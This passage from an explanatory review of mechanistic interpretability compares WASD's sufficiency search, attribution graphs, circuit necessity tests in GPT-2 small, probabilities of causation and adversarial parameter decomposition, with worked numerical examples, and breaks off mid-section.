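WASD's search can fail to reach the threshold, although Yu and colleagues argue that it always succeeds because the candidates include neurons for every token in the prompt. Suppose two neurons secure the output only when both are held, like the inputs of an AND gate. Since neither helps alone, the search discards each in turn and never retries them. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping ten candidate rules at once and, as a last resort, using the rule that fixes the entire input, which always works. WASD has no such fallback, since holding every neuron at 6.5 times its maximum wouldn't recreate the original run. Yu and colleagues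 do acknowledge that the search may settle on a rule that isn't the best one, so the rule may not be the smallest either.

The "neurons" in Yu and colleagues' paper are almost certainly transcoder features. The paper defines them as neurons of the language model itself, but takes their activations and contributions from circuit-tracer. Hanna and colleagues describe the nodes in circuit-tracer's graphs as features of auxiliary models, and for Gemma 2 the auxiliary models are transcoders. Yu and colleagues also say that the replacement model makes a single neuron more likely to represent a single thing, which is true of transcoder features but often false of a model's own neurons.

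A rule with one feature can change many numbers in the residual stream at once through that feature's decoder vector, so a rule's size is not the number of Gemma's neurons it intervenes on. The size may also depend on the transcoder, because the search would have different candidates with another transcoder trained on the same model.

### Results on Gemma 2

Yu and colleagues tested WASD on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 1,820 sentences from SST-2 to classify by sentiment and 2,191 factual statements from CounterFact to complete. For comparison, they took the 3, 5 or 10 features with the highest contributions in circuit-tracer's graph and held them at a multiple of their original activations. For each group size, they chose the multiple that gave the highest average precision.

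They also measured instability, by adding a neutral opening such as "Note that," or "In fact," and running the method again. If r is the first set of features and r′ the second, instability is the share of all the features in either set that are not in both:

instability = (|r ∪ r′| − |r ∩ r′|) / |r ∪ r′|

| Method | SST-2: precision | SST-2: instability | CounterFact: precision | CounterFact: instability |
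|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, top 3 | 46.4% | 0.166 | 48.0% | 0.212 |
| Graph, top 5 | 40.9% | 0.190 | 48.7% | 0.250 |
| Graph, top 10 | 31.0% | 0.052 | 50.3% | 0.260 |
| WASD | 91.9% | 0.048 | 92.6% | 0.103 |

WASD's rules contained 1.5 features on average for SST-2 and 2.8 for CounterFact.

The search keeps adding features until precision reaches 90 per cent, so the reported precision of about 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Yu and colleagues don't report whether they measured it on new alterations or on those that guided the search. The size of the rules is more informative, because it was not obvious that one to three features could keep a model's next token unchanged across most alterations of a prompt.

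WASD is clearly ahead on stability on CounterFact. Yu and colleagues also claim a lead on SST-2, but there the graph's top 10 features are about as stable. They score 0.052 (±0.037) and WASD scores 0.048 (±0.056), so the difference is far smaller than the margins of error. The measure is also coarse for very small sets. A rule with one feature scores 0 if the feature stays the same and 1 if it changes, while a set of ten that swaps one feature scores 2/11, or 0.18. WASD's average of 0.048 could mean that about one rule in twenty changed completely. The test also covers only mild changes, because Yu and colleagues kept trying openings until one left the model's output unchanged.

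### Forcing an output and causing it

WASD's rules are sufficient when their features are forced to set values, which the features may never take on their own. The multiplier can make a component sufficient when it otherwise would not be. In the earlier example, forcing the component that favours "Rome" did not produce "Rome" on the Louvre prompt, where "Paris" won by 3 to 2. If we hold that component at 6.5 times its original value, "Rome" wins by 13 to 3, so the component passes the test only because of the multiplier.

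The paper's wording obscures this. Yu and colleagues write that they fix the neurons "to their original activation states" in the experiments, but their algorithm builds every predicate from the scaled value, and they report using the factor of 6.5 across all tasks. They never reconcile the two descriptions. "Original" probably refers to the values assigned during the search. If they did use the unscaled activations in the final test, the results would be considerably stronger evidence about the original run.

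Yu and colleagues warn that too large a scaling factor can exaggerate the importance of a single neuron and reduce the method to an analysis of whatever output that neuron promotes. To guard against this, they choose the factor by a grid search for high precision. This is a weak safeguard, because a neuron that overwhelms everything else also gives high precision.

Work on causation offers a stricter standard. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern require a sufficient cause, which is a set of variable values, to meet four conditions. The variables must actually have had those values, and setting them to those values must produce the outcome in every context. At least one of them must be part of an actual cause of the outcome, and the set must contain nothing unnecessary.

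They illustrate the first condition with a forest that burns down only if two people drop matches. Arsonists 1 and 3 each drop one. The forest would also have burned if arsonists 1 and 2 had dropped matches, but arsonist 2 dropped none, so naming that pair doesn't explain this fire. Likewise, a WASD rule doesn't explain the original run, because by construction its features were never at 6.5 times their recorded maximum in that run.

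Using the original values would fix that problem but not others. Chockler and Halpern describe a system in which A copies B, and the output is on if either is on. When everything is on, forcing A to stay on guarantees the output, but switching A off changes nothing because B is still on. Switching B off turns off both A and the output. By their definition, B is the cause and A is not, even though A passes the forcing test. A late feature in a language model could easily be like A if it only copies an earlier feature.

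There is some evidence that forcing favours a particular type of feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features per layer from sparse autoencoders for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They scored each feature on how well the tokens that activate it match the tokens it is associated with, and on how much amplifying it promotes those associated tokens in the output. Few features scored highly on both. Features that detect something in the input were common in the first half of the network, and features that drive the output were common in the last third.

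When Arad and colleagues amplified an output feature for "hair" strongly enough, the model continued "She saw a" by repeating "hair". Such a feature would pass WASD's SST-2 and CounterFact tests, because they check only the next token. The search also starts with the features that contribute most to the output token, so it probably tries such features early. In the acronym example, an amplified "say DAG" feature might be enough to produce "DAG" on almost any prompt. A rule containing only that feature would leave out how the model got the letters from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

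Yu and colleagues conclude that their method captures the "functional core" of the model's decision-making. Their results support a narrower claim, that the method finds features that can keep a chosen token as the model's output. This is useful for controlling a model, and it gives researchers a list of features to investigate. The results don't establish whether the model used those features to produce its original answer. Yu and colleagues could test this by removing the features from the original run or by holding them at their values from that run.

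### What the comparison measures

The numbers also make the comparison with attribution graphs look more direct than it is. Ameisen and colleagues meant the graphs as a source of hypotheses, and they group features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered every case. The features with the highest contributions are not a circuit and were not selected to ensure an output, whereas WASD tests each feature for this purpose before accepting it.

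On SST-2, the graph's precision also falls from 46 to 41 to 31 per cent as the number of features held rises from 3 to 5 to 10. An abductive explanation stays valid when more of the input is fixed at its actual values, because its guarantee already covers every value that the rest of the input could take. Here, holding more features makes the original output less likely, which suggests that the amplified features are disrupting the model.

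Yu and colleagues measure the precision with nothing held at the start of every search but don't report it, and that figure would help to settle this. If the model keeps its answer on 70 per cent of altered prompts with nothing held, then WASD raises that to 92 per cent and the graph's top features lower it. If the model keeps its answer on only 20 per cent, the top features help a good deal and WASD's improvement is much larger. A fairer baseline would also use the same search as WASD, for instance to find the best small set among the nodes of a pruned graph or among random active features.

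### Switching a model into Chinese

Yu and colleagues also used WASD to try to make Gemma respond to English prompts in Chinese. They started with four Chinese prompts, such as one asking for the capital of the country that contains Shanghai, and searched for features that would keep the output in Chinese, as judged by a second language model. They then held those features while Gemma completed English prompts from CounterFact. They compared this with holding the five highest-scoring features from the graphs for the Chinese prompts, and with only asking for Chinese in the prompt.

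| Method | Completions in Chinese | Similarity to the English prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASD | 89.4% | 0.287 | 251 |
| Asking in the prompt | 60.4% | 0.244 | 1,162 |
| Graph, top 5 | 14.8% | 0.218 | 332 |

This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the features worked on prompts in another language that were not used in the search. The evidence on quality is weaker. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. A value of 251 is high for fluent writing, and WASD's margin of error overlaps with that of the graph's features. The similarity score runs up to 1, so 0.287 is low, although a continuation need not resemble its prompt closely. These figures don't support the claim that the intervention doesn't disturb the rest of the model's language processing.

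Only WASD searched for features that keep the output in Chinese, so the low score for the graph's features is unsurprising. The graph ranks features by their contribution to one token, and on the Shanghai prompt its top five may have related more to Beijing or capital cities than to the Chinese language.

Hanna and colleagues used a graph for a similar purpose in the same model, but picked the features by reading their labels. Given a Spanish prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, the model normally continues "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". They report this for a single prompt, so there is no success rate to compare with WASD's 89.4 per cent. Their method is still closer to how researchers use attribution graphs than holding the five highest-scoring nodes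 is.

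## The case for testing what is necessary, and the problem of redundant parts

Holding a feature at a high value can be enough to produce an output even if that feature played no part in the original run. Removing the feature from the original run tests more directly whether the output depended on it. If the output stays the same without the feature, it is hard to say in what sense the output depended on it.

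The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its standard form in 1973, in which an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability assume this theory. It suits neural networks unusually well because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one component between the runs, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

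If removing a component changes the output, that is good evidence that the output depends on it. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that the component contributed nothing, because another component may have taken over when the first was removed.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem while studying how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

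Their circuit contains 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has already appeared. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S is the subject, "John") use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. If this account is right, repeating the indirect object, "Mary", should make the model more likely to prefer the wrong name. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated the indirect object, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated the subject.

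To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues changed only the direct paths from each head to the output and froze all the other heads. Three heads had a large positive effect. They then removed all three at once, by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names, and let the rest of the model respond. The right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent.

Other heads had changed their behaviour. Two heads that normally make the right answer less likely had a weaker effect, and one of them began to make it more likely. Several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these "backup name movers", using a cut-off that they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. The researchers suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches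 off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

The experiment with the other heads frozen measures what the name movers contributed in the ordinary run, while the second, which lets the other heads respond, measures what the model would lose without the name movers. That loss is very small, so someone who ran only the second experiment could easily conclude that the name movers don't matter.

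### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, partly because of the backup heads. Let F(C) be the average lead of the right name when everything outside circuit C is removed, and F(M) the average lead in the full model. One of these criteria, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Their circuit has a gap of 0.46 and preserves 87 per cent of the full model's lead.

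A circuit doesn't score higher on faithfulness for including backup heads. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer had a gap of only 0.1, so it scored better than the full circuit on this measure.

Completeness is meant to catch the omission. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of C

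If K is the set of name movers, removing it takes away the simpler circuit's heads that write the answer, while the model still has its backups. The full circuit did well when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads. But a greedy search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret most of them. The circuit is therefore incomplete in ways that nobody has explained. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so checking them all is infeasible.

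Minimality requires each head to make a difference when some set of other heads is removed, and the researcher can choose a different set for each head. A backup head can pass this test once the name movers are removed. Minimality is therefore weaker than necessity, and it resembles the older idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Every head in the circuit passed, but some made a difference of only about 1 per cent of the original lead.

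### Causes that are each enough

Philosophers would call the backup heads a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and prevents another from producing it. Removing the first cause at least reveals the second. Mueller argues that overdetermination is harder to detect. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Removing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause, and the same is true of the inputs of the OR gate.

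The problem also arises when activations are graded rather than all-or-nothing. Suppose a component's activation is the logistic function of a₁ + a₂ − 4, and two neurons contribute a₁ = a₂ = 8. The activation is almost exactly 1. Removing one neuron lowers it to 0.98, and removing both lowers it to 0.02. A search that discards any neuron whose removal changes the activation by less than 0.05 would discard whichever neuron it tested first, or both if it tested each one in the intact network.

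Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a faster search, because a model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A search that misses redundant causes would then be biased against those kinds.

When Mueller wrote, it was unclear how often this happens in language models. Researchers had found preemption, and there was plenty of evidence of redundancy in general, since people can prune models heavily without losing much performance. But Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a visible effect.

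### Dependence that doesn't carry through

Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

In a chain of three components, each link can pass the removal test even though the chain as a whole fails it. Let A = 1, B = 2A and the output y = 3 + B − 2A, so that B = 2 and y = 3. Removing B while leaving A in place gives y = 1, so the output depends on B. Removing A sets B to 0, so B depends on A. But the output is then 3 + 0 − 0 = 3, the same as before A was removed.

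Dependence is transitive when B lies on every path from A to the output and A can bring about every value that B can take. Mueller considers this unlikely for neurons, heads or features, because information usually travels through a layer by many parallel routes. The whole residual stream is such a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a single component.

Requiring every component of a circuit to affect the output leaves out parts that explain how the other parts arise, but accepting any component with a local effect adds many that have little to do with the behaviour.

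Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit had no connections into that feature to explain its activation. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new graph had features for particular numbers in the first layer, sequences of numbers in the next, and increasing sequences in the one after that. It also had features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than counting. This is only one example, and Mueller labelled the features by hand, but it shows that a test on the output can miss most of a mechanism.

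Mueller recommends keeping some local causes, testing on more varied data, and intervening in both directions. A component would count as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. The injection test has the same weakness as WASD's forcing test.

### Patching in both directions

Noising and denoising expose different gates, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* turns this contrast into a way of sorting the connections in a circuit. The researchers run the same search once with each kind of patching and compare the results:

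- connections found only by noising belong to AND gates
- connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates
- connections found by both belong to ADDER gates, whose inputs each contribute separately

They tried this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. To check the labels, they cut one or two connections into the same component and measured how much that component still influenced the output. They measured this influence using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

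| Gate | Both connections kept | One cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

Part of this pattern follows from the researchers sorting the connections by how they respond to patching. The OR row is still informative, because cutting the connection from one component doesn't change what the other component sends, so the other isn't switching on as a backup. This looks like the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller could not yet give an example of, at least for individual connections in a small model.

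The gates also explain why the usual criteria lead to different circuits. A circuit can match the model's output with only one input from each OR gate, but it needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates. If removing the circuit is meant to break the behaviour, the circuit must contain every OR input but needs only one input from each AND gate.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* defines completeness by this second aim, so its score in effect tests whether the circuit as a whole is necessary. This definition is simpler than Wang and colleagues' criterion and avoids the problem of sampling subsets. For one search method, Wang and colleagues' score had a standard deviation of 1.6 with five sampled subsets and 0.6 with 30, compared with 0.13 for the new score.

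The researchers then changed three existing search methods to use both kinds of patching at once. ACDC tests connections one by one, EAP estimates their effects from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The table shows the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task after removing a 1,000-connection circuit, so lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
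|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising, and adding noising makes only a small further difference. Noising is still useful because circuits found by denoising alone miss parts of AND gates and so reproduce the model's output poorly. Circuits found by combining the two are about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and with EAP they are more faithful.

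Combining the two also makes the results more repeatable. A search that needs only one input from each OR gate may pick a different one each time. Across 30 random seeds, 1,000-connection circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by about 22 more connections than the combined circuits did for ACDC, 5 more for EAP and 90 more for Edge Pruning. The combined search takes at most twice as long.

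The gates found with ACDC fit what Wang and colleagues saw. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

The labels can be wrong. They depend on the noising and denoising circuits being about the same size, and if one is much larger, ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. The researchers also acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its inputs is on. The method would label an XOR gate as an ADDER, because changing either input changes the output whether both inputs start on or both start off.

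### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Gates describe what happens in one state of the network. Another approach is to measure how often a cause is necessary or sufficient across many cases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three such probabilities for a cause X and an outcome Y that are each either present (1) or absent (0):

- PN, the probability of necessity: given that X and Y were both present, the chance that Y would have been absent without X
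- PS, the probability of sufficiency: given that both were absent, the chance that Y would have been present with X
- PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency: the chance that Y would be present with X and absent without it

*Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) notes that the probability of necessity (PN) comes up often in lawsuits, where liability can depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

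In most fields researchers can't observe both versions of a case, so they can only put limits on these numbers. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how tight the limits can be. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates their result, which includes these limits:

P(Y with X) − P(Y without X) ≤ PNS ≤ min{ P(Y with X), P(no Y without X) }

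If 70 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 40 per cent recover without it, then between 30 and 60 per cent of patients recover only if they take it. In a neural network, a researcher can find the exact number by running each prompt with and without a part and counting the prompts where the behaviour occurs only with that part.

To see what the probabilities add, suppose that in both gates A and B are each on half the time, independently of each other, and take A as the cause.

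| Gate | PN of A | PS of A | PNS of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the OR gate, A is necessary whenever B is off, so redundancy lowers A's PN without hiding A's role. But if B were on in every prompt, A's PN would be 0, which is a good reason to follow Mueller's advice about varied data. PNS alone doesn't distinguish the gates.

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) to score a model's input features. In its motivating example, a model outputs "true" only if x₁ − x₂ > 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), setting any combination of features to 0 leaves the output false. Scoring features by removing them therefore gives x₁ the same score as x₃, which the model ignores. The paper's method also perturbs inputs similar to the original,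 where changing x₁ can change the output but changing x₃ never does.

Watson and colleagues define the two probabilities differently. For a condition c and an output y:

PS = P(output is y, given that c holds)

PN = P(c holds, given that the output is y)

They compare sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall. Their PN measures the share of cases with a given output in which a condition holds. In the OR gate, A is on in two thirds of the cases where the output is 1, so its PN is 2/3. "A or B" holds in all of them, so its PN is 1. Their algorithm lists every minimal condition that reaches a chosen level of sufficiency and reports the necessity of the whole list, which reveals redundant causes.

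On 100 cases from a credit dataset, with the required precision set at 0.9, Watson and colleagues' algorithm always met the threshold, while anchors missed it in 14 per cent of cases. But the algorithm checks all combinations of inputs, so they accept that it is practical only for a moderate number of inputs and suggest grouping inputs into larger units first. A language model with millions of features would need extensive grouping.

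### Explanations that are both

If a feature can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, it matters which property an attribution method measures. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, tested this for methods that score the pixels of an image. To test necessity, they removed pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. To test sufficiency, they added pixels to a blank image in the same order and measured how quickly its confidence rose.

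A small example shows why it helps to test both removing and adding inputs. A model outputs max(x₁, x₂) and ignores x₃, and all three inputs are 1. One method ranks the inputs x₃, x₂, x₁, and another ranks them x₁, x₃, x₂. Removing inputs in either order leaves the output at 1 until the third removal, so the methods tie, even though the first ranks the irrelevant input highest. Adding inputs in order distinguishes the methods, because the second ranking gives the full output after one input and the first gives it after two.

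No method tested on 9,600 photographs with the image classifier VGG16 was best on both necessity and sufficiency. DeepLIFT, the method from Shrikumar and colleagues, did relatively well on necessity, and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, did relatively well on sufficiency.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, search for sets of inputs that meet both standards. Let f(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their values and the rest are drawn at random from a reference distribution. Then f(all) is the original output and f(none) is the baseline. For a set S:

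- the sufficiency gap is the distance between f(S) and f(all)
- the necessity gap is the distance between f(everything outside S) and f(none)

S is sufficient or necessary within a tolerance ε if the corresponding gap is at most ε. This definition of necessity is stricter than the usual one because removing S must return the output all the way to the baseline. A necessary set must therefore contain all the redundant causes, such as both inputs of the OR gate.

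The combined measure is a weighted average:

combined gap = α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

Because neither gap can be negative, a set with a combined gap of ε has a sufficiency gap of at most ε/α and a necessity gap of at most ε/(1 − α). When α = ½, both gaps are at most 2ε. If S and the remaining inputs are treated as two players in a game, reducing the combined gap at α = ½ also raises the lower bound on the Shapley value of S, which measures how much is attributed to S.

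Bharti and colleagues tested this on a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every one. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could miss a bleed that the model had detected. Masking the necessary set in one scan lowered the model's prediction to about 0.64, its prediction for an average image. If that figure is a probability, the model still rated a haemorrhage more likely than not, so "necessary" here means necessary for a prediction above the baseline.

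A model that detects smiles gave a similar result. The mouth was sufficient for the model to detect a smile, but when the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth, the new faces still smiled and the model still detected the smiles. The necessary set added mainly the dimples and eyes to the mouth. Several popular attribution methods found sufficient sets in these experiments, but none reliably found necessary ones.

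These experiments concern inputs, but the same measure also applies to internal components. The combined search in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds two distances. The first, a sufficiency gap, is between the model's output and its output when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. The second, a necessity gap, is between the fully corrupted output and the output when only the circuit is corrupted. Apart from a constant factor, their sum is the combined measure with equal weights. The weights matter, because in Bharti and colleagues' tests on tabular data the best set of a given size changed considerably as α moved from 0 to 1.

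## The case for explaining the computation itself

Tests of necessity and sufficiency identify components that matter for an output, but they don't describe how those components combine to produce it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a full explanation has to include this, and that a reader should be able to calculate the output from the explanation alone. They present their method as a step towards such an explanation and accept that it doesn't yet provide one.

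### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

A computational graph contains the operation that computes each node's value from its inputs, whereas each edge in an attribution graph is a single number for how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt.

Two small networks can have the same attribution graph but compute different functions. Suppose one outputs A + B and the other outputs A × B + 1. When A and B are both 1, both networks output 2. A common way to calculate an attribution is to multiply a component's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This gives 1 for A and 1 for B in both networks. Removing A alone lowers the output to 1 in both. But if A and B both rise to 3, one network outputs 6 and the other outputs 10, a difference no one could predict from the attributions.

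The objection is only partly fair to Ameisen and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models". In their local replacement model, the connecting function is known, because each feature adds up its incoming edges and applies a threshold. But the sums are correct only with the attention patterns and error terms from a run of the original model on the same prompt, so each new prompt requires running the original model again.

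### Splitting the weights into pieces

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights help to carry it out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore take the weights apart. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one input direction, v, and writes along one output direction, u. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), then for the input (2, 5) the piece takes the dot product with v, which is 2, and multiplies u by it to give (0, 6). A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, because a layer may contain more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

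A matrix like this can be split in endless ways, so the method needs criteria for a good split. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) proposes that the parts should add up to the original weights, that each should be as simple as possible, and that the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

Braun and colleagues' method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a more scalable method that tests the parts by removing them at random. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the most damaging removals.

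For each input, a separate network predicts how important every piece is at every token position. The prediction, g, runs from 0 (the model can do without the piece) to 1 (the model needs it). Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report, this network has roughly 540 million parameters, compared with 28 million in the matrices they decompose. Nobody has explained how the network makes its predictions, so the method identifies which pieces matter on an input but not why.

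The predictions determine how far each piece may be removed. During a test, the researchers multiply each piece by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

A piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1. The remainder Δ always has g = 0. Ideally, the output should stay about the same for every possible choice of r:

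for all r: f(x | masked weights) ≈ f(x | original weights)

Nobody can check every choice, so training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

- L_adversarial is the KL divergence between the original output and the output under masks that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
- L_random is the same divergence when r is random.
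- L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, averaged over token positions. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the term closer to a plain count of the pieces in use.
- L_frequency multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + G), where G is the piece's total gᵖ over the whole batch of texts.
- L_remainder is the average squared size of the entries of Δ.

The frequency term discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. If every importance is 0 or 1, a piece used at 8 positions adds 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 to the total before averaging. Two pieces used at 4 positions each together add 2 × 4 × log₂5 = 18.6, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate this term by description length, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

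### Why removing everything else at once is too weak

For Bushnaq and colleagues, it isn't enough that the important parts are sufficient when kept. If S is the set of important parts, every larger set that contains S must also be sufficient, including sets in which some of the other parts are only partly present:

for every set T that contains S: f(x | T) ≈ f(x | all parts)

They call a decomposition that meets this condition mechanistically faithful. It should correctly predict that removing any combination of unimportant parts won't change the output.

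Two parts that cancel each other out show why the extra condition matters. Suppose "her" leads "his" by 2 logits, part A adds 5 to that lead, and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the lead at 2, so a test that removes them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing A alone gives a lead of −3, and the model answers "his". Under the extra condition, both parts are important.

The weaker test also accepts explanations that have nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine building a lookup table of the training data, with one component for each data point and weights chosen only to give the right output on that point. Each component has importance 1 on its own data point and 0 on all others. They add a final component, always unimportant, so that all the components sum to the original weights.

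A network with two weights is enough to see this. Let the weights be (1, 2), so that the input (1, 1) gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the input (2, 1) gives 2 + 2 = 4. The invented components could be:

| Component | Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the input (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| For the input (2, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Remainder | (−2, −2) | −4 | −6 |
| All together | (1, 2) | 3 | 4 |

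Each input's own component gives the right answer by itself, and the three components add up to the true weights. The explanation is therefore exact and uses one component per input, but neither invented component resembles the network. Removing only the remainder makes the explanation fail, because the two invented components together give 7 instead of 3 on the input (1, 1).

A transcoder can learn something like a lookup table without anyone designing it to. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that takes absolute values, and repeated one data point in the training set. The transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the network treats it like any other. It memorised the point because training favoured using few features. Olah describes the work as preliminary, and it concerns a toy network.

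Bushnaq and colleagues report evidence that their stricter test prevents this kind of memorising. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, the number the method used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

The stricter test doesn't solve the problem of redundant parts. In the OR gate with both inputs on, the set containing only A passes, because the output stays at 1 whether B is on, off or partly on. The method can therefore class B as unimportant, even though B alone would also produce an output of 1. This also means that A isn't necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fully important piece as one that can't be removed without affecting the output, but their condition doesn't guarantee this.

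### Combining explanations of single inputs

The main attraction of the stricter test is that explanations of single inputs can be put together. Suppose the set S₁ explains the output on one prompt and S₂ explains it on another. The combined set contains S₁, so it has to work on the first prompt. It also contains S₂, so it has to work on the other one:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

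Sets that are merely sufficient when kept have no such guarantee, because a part that S₂ adds could disrupt the computation that S₁ describes. This happened with the two invented components.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single prompts into accounts of narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, and then into accounts of broader ones. This would address a problem that Hanna and colleagues left open with circuit-tracer. This approach works only if the decomposition withstands the removals, and Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether theirs withstands enough of them.

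### Results on a small language model

They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 pieces, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each token position, an average of 205 pieces, or about 2 per cent of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

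The table gives the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss. All rows except the first leave out Δ.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
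| Unimportant pieces removed to random degrees | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces together reproduce the model well, but the important pieces alone do noticeably worse, performing like the original model after about an eighth of its training. So some of what the model has learned must lie in pieces the method classes as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder for a single layer of GPT-4 scored only 10 per cent on the same measure, but they caution that such comparisons depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

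The adversarial test is harder. An optimiser looks for the most damaging way to remove unimportant pieces, and with more steps it finds worse ones:

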